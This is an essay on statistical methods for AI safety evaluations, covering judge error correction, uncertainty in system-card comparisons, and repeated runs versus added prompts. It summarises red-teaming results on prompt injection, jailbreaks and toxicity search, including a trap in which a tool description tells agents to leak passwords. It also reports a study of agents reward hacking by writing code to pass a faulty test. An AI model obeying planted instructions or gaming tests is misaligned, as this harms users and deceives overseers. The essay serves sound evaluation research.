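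Repeated attempts make this worse, because each response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model never responds unsafely, the judge's false-positive rate is 2% and its errors are independent. The judge would report at least one success on 64% of prompts after 50 attempts per prompt, and on more than 99.9% after 392. Errors on similar responses are probably not independent, so the real figures would be lower. Even so, measuring a many-attempt rate requires a far more accurate judge than measuring a one-attempt rate does.

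### How accurate safety judges are

The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. At least one judge must have had quite different error rates on the two models, unless the judges applied different definitions of success.

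*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges against human labels, using responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often close to 50% accurate, and their accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. The HarmBench judge, for example, was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% accurate on those of a larger Gemma model. Agreement among the judges was a poor guide to accuracy, since on some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous but wrong.

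The coin-flip comparison needs care because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, 6,642 in all. The sample therefore left out the obvious refusals that make up most of an ordinary evaluation. If obvious refusals were 95% of responses, a judge that recognised all of them and guessed on the rest would be 97.5% accurate overall. But the attack success rate depends heavily on the other 5%, so the finding is still worrying.

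The human labels suggest that many of the flagged responses were false alarms. People rated 1,437 of them harmful, which is 22% by the paper's counts, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. After this correction, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling went from the highest success rate on one model to the lowest. The corrected rates may be too low because they leave out any harmful responses that the first judge missed.

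The researchers also offer a reduced benchmark of 41 kinds of request, on which judges are more accurate, averaging 70%. Using it would make the measurement more accurate but change the quantity being estimated, because it leaves out harms that are hard for judges to recognise.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the observed rate can be turned round:

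*t* = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. For the example above, it gives (2.88% − 2%)/0.88, or 1%. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both error rates by having people label some of the responses the judge labelled.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how much uncertainty this adds. Let *o* be the observed rate among *n* judged responses, and suppose people have also labelled *m*₁ unsafe and *m*₀ safe responses. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

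[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *t*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁]/(TPR − FPR)².

The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from estimating the judge's error rates. Judging more responses reduces only the first term. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² increases the total, greatly so when the judge barely distinguishes safe from unsafe responses.

A second method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the judge's average error directly, as the judge's rate minus the human rate on the labelled sample. It then subtracts this error from the judge's rate on the large sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A tuned version gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. For yes-or-no labels,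 the tuned version is as precise in large samples as any method can be without further assumptions.

The table applies these formulas to the example with a true rate of 1%, assuming that the judge labels 10,000 independent responses and that people correctly label another 1,000 chosen at random, ten of which are unsafe.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
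| Judge alone | 2.9% | 0.17 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1% | 0.55 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1% | 0.48 |
| Human labels alone | 1% | 0.31 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1% | 0.27 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, from about 2.6% to 3.2%, but that interval doesn't contain the true rate. Both simple corrections remove the bias but are less precise than using only the 1,000 human labels. Even with tuning, adding the judge's 10,000 labels improves only slightly on the human labels alone.

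A judge is generally less useful when the true rate is low. The results of Lee and colleagues imply that a judge that is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe responses makes the Rogan–Gladen estimate more precise than human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At 98% accuracy, the lower limit is still about 2%. They tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

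Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction to prediction-powered inference, because it still works when the share of unsafe responses differs between the labelled set and the evaluation. This lets an evaluator reuse old labels or deliberately collect more unsafe examples. But the correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that they change with the model and the attack. For comparing two models, it seems safer to have people label a fresh random sample of each model's responses, and the tuned method is then the better choice. If fresh labels are too expensive, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers another method that builds both error rates into the estimate and can let them vary by type of response.

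None of these methods can correct the human labels. If people disagree about what counts as unsafe, the evaluator has to decide on the success criteria before an error rate is meaningful.

### Why statistical tests are still necessary

Even with a valid measure, rates can differ by chance. Chouldechova and colleagues themselves call a hypothesis test the minimum for a claim that goes beyond the observed cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that a benchmark score can be interpreted only if the sample is large enough and the test data are independent of the models.

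In their experiment, plain repetition succeeded on 83% of 160 prompts, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 77% to 89%. The best attack's 88% lies inside that interval, so even if the two studies had used the same judge, the five-point gap would have been weak evidence that the attack was better than plain repetition.

A test can also take the judge's errors into account. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that a model's failure rate is at or above a chosen limit. It converts that limit into the rate the judge would report, then subtracts a margin for sampling error and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With the error rates in the example, a limit of 3% becomes a reported rate of 4.6%. Given the same 10,000 judged and 1,000 human-labelled responses, the model would pass at the 0.05 level only if the judge reported a rate below about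 3.7%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, that threshold would be about 4.3%.

In the researchers' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, the test kept false passes to about 5%. It detected acceptable models more often than a test on human labels alone when the judge was good, and less often when the judge was poor. The 5% guarantee is only approximate, because it relies on normal approximations that the researchers warn may not hold when failures are rare. The example's labelled sample contains only ten unsafe responses, so the guarantee would be less reliable there.

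## What published safety comparisons report

Few published evaluations of language models report the uncertainty in their comparisons. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. In Arcuri and Briand's second review, 35% of papers on randomised algorithms used statistical tests.

The 16% figure describes benchmarks in general. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six conferences on machine learning and language processing, filtered them with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read those that remained. Only 8.1% of the selected papers, about 36, measured alignment, the category closest to safety. The review covers only papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, so it leaves out the documents in which developers compare new models with old ones. It also groups intervals and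 tests together.

The experts' readings are somewhat noisy. A second reviewer read 46 of the papers, and agreement between reviewers averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Agreement on the use of statistics may well have been higher, since an interval or a test is easier to spot than a contested definition.

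A review of this kind shows what researchers reported, not how many of their conclusions were wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that the 16% figure does not mean every reported difference is noise. A difference may be too large to be chance even if nobody tested it, and a statistically significant difference may come from a faulty judge. Checking a conclusion usually requires the individual results or a new experiment, though published counts sometimes allow a rough check.

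### Ranges without definitions

Developers publish many of their safety comparisons in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the second half of 2026, includes a ± range for many of the rates it reports.

One test uses single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, ± 0.73 points. The earlier Claude Opus 5 did so for 96.34%, ± 0.16 points. Anthropic notes that the new model scored almost two points lower and traces most of the gap to requests about illegal substances. It does not state the number of prompts with these results, define the ranges, or give an interval or test for the difference.

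If the ranges are 95% intervals, the 95% interval for the 1.67-point gap runs from about 0.9 to 2.4 points, ignoring any gain from pairing. If the ranges are single standard errors, it runs from 0.2 to 3.1. Both intervals exclude zero, so Fable 5.1 probably did worse on prompts like these. This conclusion is less secure if the seven languages contain translations of the same requests and the ranges don't account for this. Miller's clustering correction nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics benchmark with that structure. Doubling the standard error here would leave the first interval just above zero but widen the second to include zero.

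The two ranges are also hard to reconcile with each other. Fable 5.1's range is more than four times as wide as Opus 5's, although the rates are similar. The usual formula for independent responses would produce this difference only if Opus 5 had given roughly 15 times as many responses. Otherwise, Anthropic must have calculated the two ranges differently.

Some of the ranges include impossible values. Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate on child safety is 99.90% ± 0.15, a range that extends above 100%. This suggests that Anthropic used the normal approximation. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no range, although a model with no failures in a test can still fail later.

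### "Within the margin of error"

Anthropic sometimes uses the ± ranges as an informal test of whether two models differ. In longer conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time (± 6) and Claude Mythos 5 did so 89% of the time (± 5). Anthropic describes the results as within the margin of error. That description is fair if the ranges are 95% intervals, because the 5-point difference would then have a margin of error of about 8 points.

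The wording is more of a problem when the test is small. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model behaved appropriately 60% of the time and Mythos 5 54%, both ± 14. Anthropic calls overall performance in this area comparable. Even if the ranges are 95% intervals, the change could be anywhere from 14 points worse to 26 points better. About 47 independent conversations would give ranges of ± 14. Readers could easily take "comparable" as evidence that nothing changed, but the test was too small to show that.

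The same table gives some indication of how much this score varies by chance. Claude Fable 5 scored 58%, four points above Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model, with stronger safeguards added to Fable. If that was already true of version 5, and Anthropic tested both without those safeguards, the four points are the difference between two runs of the same model.

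The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes election-integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's but within the margin of error. It also describes the harmless-response rate as slightly lower, but doesn't state whether that difference was within the margin of error.

Anthropic takes precautions that many benchmark papers lack. It reports results for older models alongside the new one and warns that routine updates to the tests have changed the older models' scores since earlier cards, so models are best compared within a single card. Under several tables, it notes that the bold type marking the best score ignores the margin of error. It has also standardised on eight runs per model, citing tighter error bars and reproducibility, for a test in which a second model, allowed 400 calls, tries to get help with cyberattacks.

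### Eleven hundred attempts or 110 scenarios

The number of independent observations matters most in Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. For agents that use a browser, Anthropic built 110 scenarios and made ten attempts at each. With the extra safeguards switched off, the results were:

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
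|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 |

These rates come without ranges, but the counts can be tested. Fable 5.1 had 29 successful attempts and Fable 5 had about 66. If all the attempts were independent, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.0002. Comparing scenarios instead, 10 against 18, gives a p-value of 0.16.

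The smaller p-value overstates the evidence because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. All 29 of Fable 5.1's successes came from ten scenarios. The larger p-value is probably too cautious because it doesn't account for how often each attack worked or for both models facing the same scenarios. A paired comparison of the models' success rates on each scenario would avoid both problems, but it requires the individual results.

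Fable 5.1 passes some requests to older models, and 21 of its 29 failures happened after such a handover, 20 of them while Claude Opus 4.8 was handling the request. The 2.64% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how vulnerable the combined system was, but it is misleading as a measure of Fable 5.1 alone.

### Bare percentages

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals and obtain help with hacking. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI gives only these percentages.

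Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 32.5 points. If 91.5% is a simple share of responses, there were at least 47 responses, the smallest number that can give a share rounding to 91.5%. With 47 independent responses from each model, Fisher's test would give a p-value below 0.001. The missing sample size would matter more if OpenAI had combined many requests with only a handful of jailbreak techniques. Astra might then have become good at resisting those few techniques, and even hundreds of responses would provide little evidence about its resistance to others.

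OpenAI has been more careful about tests that found no failures. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it expanded the alignment section's discussion of limitations, adding a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Twenty runs for the judges, one for the models

Some researchers who test the safety of language models come from software engineering and cite Arcuri and Briand directly. In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) present a tool that automatically writes unsafe prompts, sends them to a model and has a judge model label the responses. They followed Arcuri and Briand's guidance for one part of their study and departed from it for the other.

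Ugarte and colleagues compared eight candidate judges. Each judge labelled the same 706 responses, half of them safe and half unsafe, 20 times. The unit of comparison was one run over the whole set, so each judge had 20 accuracy scores. They first used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which extends the U test to more than two groups. They then compared the judges in pairs, adjusted the p-values for the number of comparisons and calculated A12. GPT-3.5 was the most accurate, at 93% against 86% for GPT-4. Every run of GPT-3.5 was more accurate than every run of GPT-4, so A12 took its most extreme value, and the p-value was below 0.0001.

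The other judges' results show how A12 can mislead when runs barely vary. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both had an accuracy of 0.86 in the paper's table, yet the p-value was 0.015 and A12 was 0.15, far from the neutral 0.5. GPT-4o correctly labelled, on average, fewer than four more of the 706 responses than GPT-4, but it did so consistently across runs, which is what A12 measures. If the 706 responses are a sample of those a judge might be given, the gap is about half a percentage point with a standard error of roughly 1.8 points (ignoring pairing), which is no evidence that either judge would do better on new responses.

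GPT-3.5's lead over GPT-4 is large enough to remain after that change of sample. But all 706 responses came from GPT-3.5 itself, so the comparison doesn't measure how well GPT-3.5 judges other models' responses.

Ugarte and colleagues ran each prompt once in the safety tests. They generated 1,260 prompts with each of three versions of the tool, drew another 1,260 from an existing data set as a baseline, and counted the unsafe responses from seven models. They explain that repeating the tests would have taken too much time and money and that the number of prompts was large enough. A set of 1,260 prompts can support a comparison without repeated runs, but the comparison still needs a statistical test or an interval, and the paper gives neither for these counts.

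This omission probably does not change the conclusion for most of the models, because at least two versions of the tool found more than twice as many unsafe responses as the baseline. Llama 3 is an exception. Ugarte and colleagues write that two versions "significantly outperformed" the baseline on it, but the better of the two found 22% more unsafe responses, or about 72 compared with the baseline's 59. Fisher's test on these counts, each out of 1,260, gives a p-value of 0.28.

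### A hundred searches for toxic responses

*ASTRAL* does not adapt its prompts to the tested model's responses. EvoTox, the tool described in *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), searches for increasingly toxic responses in rounds. It starts with one prompt and has a language model rewrite it in five ways. The tested model answers each version, and an automatic scorer rates the toxicity of the answers. If the highest new score at least equals the old one, the prompt that produced it starts the next round. Otherwise, EvoTox keeps the old prompt. A session lasts ten rounds, or 50 tests.

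EvoTox is a randomised search algorithm of the kind Arcuri and Briand's recommendations cover, and the EvoTox researchers followed almost all of them. They repeated each session 100 times and used the U test and A12 to compare the highest toxicity scores, separately for each of 11 pairings of a tested model with a prompt-writing model. The rival methods included random search, two standard sets of harmful prompts, a collection of known jailbreaks and an evolutionary attack called AutoDAN. EvoTox beat all of them in every pairing where the comparison was possible, with p-values below 0.0001 and A12 above 0.9.

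Reporting each pairing separately also showed an exception that an average would have hidden. The researchers tried giving the prompt writer a history of its earlier attempts. In ten pairings, the search worked better without the history, with A12 between 0.71 and 0.89. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote prompts to test itself, the history made no visible difference (A12 = 0.51, p = 0.85).

The large effect sizes depend on what the researchers chose to measure. EvoTox searches for high scores from the same toxicity scorer later used to compare the methods, whereas AutoDAN searches for prompts that the model will not refuse. AutoDAN had the lowest refusal rate, but its responses were much less toxic. Known jailbreaks sometimes produced a higher peak score than EvoTox despite scoring lower on average, so an evaluator concerned with the single worst response might rank the methods differently.

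These tests compare methods of finding toxic responses. The paper discusses the safety of the models more briefly, describing Llama 3 as having the strongest safety mechanisms because it refused most often under every method. The paper counts refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and does not apply the U tests to these counts. Its comparison of models is therefore not statistically tested, even though it follows the guidance closely for its main question.

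### Writing down the analysis first

False alarms become more common when teams use p-values to choose which results to publish. Suppose a team compares two models on five independent measures of safety, and the models are equally safe on all five. The chance that at least one measure gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the team publishes only that measure, readers cannot know about the other four.

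Preregistration addresses this problem by having researchers file a dated plan, before collecting data, that sets out their hypotheses, sample size, outcome measure and analysis. Readers can then check the published analysis against the plan and treat anything added later as exploratory. For a safety comparison, the plan would fix the prompts, the judge, the number of runs and the size of difference that matters before anyone sees the new model's results.

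Sumer Vaid preregistered the 17 experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which tested whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. Writing code to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, and the instructions forbade it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

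Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file showing which of their teammates' earlier submissions had passed. In the first round, when the file was still empty and no agent could have copied another, 133 of 408 agents cheated (33%). The difference from 7% would easily be statistically significant, but it would not by itself show that working in a team encourages cheating.

In a third experiment, Vaid traced the increase to the instructions. The version for teams contained a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated (44%). The first-round difference was real, but the wording had caused it. Preregistration would not have revealed this, because a preregistered comparison can still be confounded, so the wording had to be tested separately.

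The later rounds need a different analysis because agents can read one another's work by then, so their choices are no longer independent. The strength of the evidence depends more on the number of teams than on the number of agents.

Developers could also preregister the result that would change a decision. Anthropic had teams attempt demanding biology tasks with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, which concerns help with novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what estimate would have triggered the threshold.

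## Whether to repeat runs or add prompts

An evaluator who can collect 5,000 responses from a model could send it 500 prompts ten times each or 5,000 prompts once each. Arcuri and Briand's advice to aim for 1,000 runs per artifact favours the first design, and Miller's approach favours the second. Much of the disagreement disappears once the evaluator states whether the claim is about the prompts tested or about others like them.

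### These 500 prompts, or others like them

Suppose a model responds unsafely to 10% of harmful prompts half the time and never to the rest, so its unsafe-response rate is 5%. In Miller's variance formula, differences between prompts contribute 0.0225 and randomness in the responses contributes 0.025. The evaluator draws 500 prompts at random.

The standard error for a claim about similar prompts in general is 0.97 percentage points with one response per prompt and 0.71 with ten. More responses cannot reduce it below 0.67, because the 500 prompts may by chance include more or fewer than 50 risky ones. That chance variation doesn't affect a claim about these 500 prompts only, so the standard error for such a claim is 0.71 points with one response per prompt and 0.22 with ten.

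If new prompts are freely available, adding them is much better for the general claim than repeating runs. Sending 1,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of 0.69 points, which is slightly lower than the error from sending 500 prompts ten times each and takes a fifth as many responses. Sending 5,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of 0.31 points.

Wang considers the narrower claim appropriate only when the questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. Such cases are probably more common in safety evaluations than in ability tests. For example, a developer may keep a list of prompts that caused past incidents and want to know whether an update has made any of them work again. Adding other prompts would not show this, so the developer has to repeat runs on the listed ones.

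### A perfect effect size on 164 problems

In *SafeLLM4SE*, Ortin (2026) adapts Arcuri and Briand's guidance to language models used in software engineering, and recommends adaptive sampling instead of a fixed number of runs. The evaluator chooses a minimum number of runs, a target width for the confidence interval and a token budget. After completing the minimum, the evaluator adds one run at a time, recalculating the interval after each, until it is narrow enough or the budget runs out. Models with more consistent results therefore need fewer runs.

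For independent samples, Ortin recommends the U test, Cliff's delta and a bootstrap interval for the difference. For paired samples, Ortin recommends the signed-rank test, a matching rank-based effect size and a bootstrap that resamples whole pairs. Ortin warns that paired yes-or-no results may need another test, but does not name one.

For the case study, Ortin compared the coding ability of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, using a temperature of 2 to exaggerate the randomness. Each run was an attempt at all 164 problems. Gemini reached the target width of one percentage point after the minimum of 30 runs, and Qwen needed 67. Gemini averaged 93.4% and Qwen 82.4%, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from 10.3 to 11.6 points. Every Gemini run scored higher than every Qwen run, so Cliff's delta was 1, the highest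 possible value.

Ortin states that the intervals for the two averages describe repeated runs on these 164 problems. The published figures also allow a rough calculation for new problems. A yes-or-no result with average *p* has a total variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The spread between runs shows how much of that comes from randomness in the responses, and the rest comes from differences between problems. Those differences imply a standard error of about 1.6 points for Gemini and 2.2 for Qwen, and an interval for the gap of roughly 5.7 to 16.3 points, ignoring any gain from pairing. Gemini would probably score higher on similar problems too, but this interval is about eight times as wide as the published one.

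The effect size of 1 is a poor guide to how large the gap is. Each run's score averages 164 results, so random variation mostly cancels out and a model's run scores lie close together. The 11-point gap was nearly five times the typical random difference between a Gemini run and a Qwen run. A gap half as large would still have given a Cliff's delta of about 0.98. If Cliff's delta is calculated on single solutions instead of whole runs, it equals the difference between the success rates, 0.11. That is below the conventional threshold for a small effect that Ortin quotes.

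The same thing happens with safety results. Suppose a second model responds unsafely half the time to 12% of prompts, so its unsafe response rate is 6%, compared with 5% for the first model. Cliff's delta between the two models' run scores is about 0.66 if each run covers 500 prompts and 0.997 if each run covers 5,000, although neither model has changed. Calculated on single responses, delta is 0.01 in both cases.

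### What repetition bought in two coding studies

Zhou and colleagues measured how much repetition can help. In the notation used earlier, with *V* for the variance between prompts and *W* for the variance from the responses, unlimited repetition reduces the variance of a score by a factor of at most

1 + *W*/*V*.

For their models on 99 programming problems, this ceiling ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited runs could therefore narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. For the model in the 500-prompt example, the ceiling is 2.1 and the interval could narrow by 31%. Zhou and colleagues also used intervals meant for new problems to compare models ranked next to each other on their leaderboard, and could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs.

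They warn that the ceiling depends on the problems and on the temperature, which was 0.3. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would have a higher ceiling.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) argue for repeated runs. They tested coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. They combined three models with two temperatures and two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools), and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier.

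Agents may be especially variable because an early difference affects everything that follows. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. In one run the agent then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures don't account for the choice of tasks, so they apply only to the 500 tasks tested. For an agent that solves about 34% of tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that random variation between runs and differences between tasks contribute about equally to the variance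 of a single result. If two such agents' success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the gap for new tasks would stay above 1.2 points no matter how many runs the evaluator added. A two-point gap would then never become significant as a claim about new tasks, although it could if the correlation were 0.9.

### A safety benchmark with four runs per task

The best safety data on this question come from *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 212 tasks that each contained a trap. In one, a tool's description told the agent to attach its environment variables, which included passwords, to an ordinary query. A program checked whether the harm had happened, which avoids the noise of a judge model. The study covered 11 models in up to five harnesses (also called scaffolds), with four runs of every task. It counted a task only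 if the agent had completed a harmless version in all four runs, so that agents weren't rated safe merely because they couldn't do the task.

Averaged over all models, the attack success rate was 46.0% with one attempt, 51.0% within two, 53.4% within three and 55.0% within four. In 45% of the combinations of task, model and harness, the agent caused no harm in any of the four runs, and in 37% it caused harm in all of them. The outcome varied between runs in the other 18%.

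The published counts give a ceiling on repetition for each model if each pairing of task and harness is treated as a separate prompt. The ceiling ranges from about 1.15 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.81 for Qwen3.5-4B. Its median is 1.36, very close to the 1.34 that Zhou and colleagues found for coding ability. For estimating one model's rate on new tasks, extra runs seem to help about as little in this safety test as in the coding test.

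The extra runs were more informative about attackers who can try again. With one attempt, the rates for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max were almost equal, at 59.9% and 59.0%. Within four attempts, they were 67.4% and 73.8%. A single run per task could not have revealed this gap, though some of it may come from slight differences in the tasks and harnesses counted for each model.

### Why comparisons can favour repetition

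Wang found that random variation in the responses usually matters more than the choice of questions. This seems to contradict these low ceilings, mainly because the ceilings apply to one model's score, whereas Wang studied gaps between two models on the same questions, where pairing removes much of the variation between questions.

Extending the example shows how much this matters. Model A still responds unsafely half the time to 10% of prompts, and Model B responds unsafely 40% of the time to 10% of prompts, so the true gap is one percentage point. The table gives standard errors for new prompts, in percentage points.

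| Quantity | 500 prompts, one response each | 500 prompts, ten responses each | 5,000 prompts, one response each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's rate | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Gap, if both models have the same risky prompts | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Gap, if they have no risky prompts in common | 1.34 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

Ten responses to each of 500 prompts are almost as good as 5,000 different prompts when the same prompts are risky for both models. If the models have different weaknesses, the standard error is still about as large as the gap between them, even with repeated responses.

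Wang's strongest examples come from closely related models. One training experiment compared two versions trained from the same starting model on SWE-Bench-Verified. The choice of questions contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as randomness in the answers did. Averaging each question's results over five successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model during training) raised the gap between the two versions from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

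Wang's data do not cover safety. Data from Feng and colleagues do, and they suggest that the choice of tasks may matter more when an improvement is large. On 227 of the 719 pairings of task and harness that they could compare, Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm at least once and its successor, Opus 4.8, never did. The reverse happened on seven. When Opus 4.6 failed a task, it usually failed in all four runs. The improvement was therefore concentrated on particular tasks, and a test with fewer of those tasks would have shown a smaller improvement, however often the evaluators repeated it. For a small update to a model, Wang's result is probably the better guide.

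Sometimes an evaluator should use extra calls to add questions, instruction wordings or models instead of repeating runs. Messing found that questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in a 200-question knowledge test. Messing's procedure therefore added questions until none were left and then varied the wording of the instructions, instead of repeating identical calls. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) reports a similar result for models rating how appropriately people use a second language, a task closer to judging than to taking a test. Five identical runs raised the reliability of the ratings from 0.74 to 0.78, while four wordings of the instructions raised it to 0.84 and three different models to 0.87. If this carries over to safety, adding a second judge would help more than running the first judge again.

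### Refusals that flip

People who argue for repeating safety tests usually cite studies showing that a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more above that. This recommendation is based on how often the label from a few responses matches the majority label across all the responses collected. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, agreement rose from 90.3% with one response to 94.8% with three.

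That is a sensible target for someone who needs the right label for each prompt, for example to list the prompts that need work. It matters less for a model's overall rate. A single response to a borderline prompt will often differ from the majority, but such errors occur in both directions and the average over many prompts remains unbiased.

Taking a majority vote, which Larsen suggests for high-stakes decisions, can make the estimated rate less accurate. If a model responds unsafely 40% of the time to a tenth of the prompts and never to the rest, its true rate is 4%. Single responses give 4% on average. A majority vote over three responses gives 3.5%, and over a very large number it gives zero, because most responses to every prompt are safe. Evaluators who collect several responses should average them.

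Flips matter more when people can try again. Larsen estimated how many attempts an attacker would need in cases where a model had fully complied with a prompt at least once in 20 responses. The median was two, and 69% of these cases would take five or fewer. The estimate leaves out prompts that might have worked after the 20th attempt, so it describes the cases where an attack succeeds more easily.

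*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* repeatedly sampled GPT-4o mini's responses to 100 harmful prompts to find the one the model refused least often. It found a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. One response per prompt can show that the model complied with a prompt, but not whether it nearly always complies with that prompt or did so by chance.

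*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) criticises most studies of this kind for reporting the instability rate without converting it into an expected number of incidents. The conversion can change which prompts look important. If users send a common request 100,000 times a month and the model fails on it once in every 1,000, the developer should expect 100 failures a month. Ten test responses to that request would contain no failure 99% of the time. For a request this common, thousands of runs of one prompt may be more useful than thousands of new prompts.

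### Stopping when the result looks good

If evaluators add runs or prompts in batches, test for a difference after every batch, and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, false alarms become more common, because the 5% limit applies to one test at a sample size fixed in advance. When two models are equally safe, testing after each of five equal batches gives about a 14% chance of a significant result at some point. The chance rises to 19% with ten batches and 37% with 100. The estimated gap between the models also tends to be too large, because evaluators stop when chance has pushed it up.

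Ortin's rule is safer because it depends on the width of the interval. The width reflects how variable the results are, not which model is ahead, so evaluators who follow the rule do not keep sampling until a difference appears. The rule can still distort results when failures are rare. Suppose an evaluator samples at least 30 single responses and stops once the Wilson interval is no more than ten percentage points wide. If the first 35 responses are all safe, the interval is narrow enough and sampling stops with an estimated failure rate of zero. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would produce 35 safe responses in a row 17% of the time. The interval would still contain the true rate, because it extends to 9.9%, but the estimate of zero would be misleading. Ortin advises evaluators to report the stopping rule and assess it together with the interval's coverage.

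Sequential methods let evaluators look at the results early without extra false alarms. In the simplest kind, evaluators fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at each. With five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

Another kind needs no fixed schedule and works like a bet. The evaluator sends new, independent prompts to models A and B and counts only those where exactly one model responds unsafely. If the models are equally safe, that model is equally likely to be A or B. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.4 whenever B is the unsafe one and by 0.6 whenever A is. These factors average 1, so the bet is fair if the models are equally safe. The chance that a fair bet ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator can check after every prompt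 and declare B less safe as soon as the stake reaches 20. If B is the unsafe one on 70% of the counted prompts, this takes just under 40 counted prompts on average. Confidence sequences apply the same idea to intervals. In 95% of studies they contain the true value at every sample size, so they are wider than ordinary intervals.

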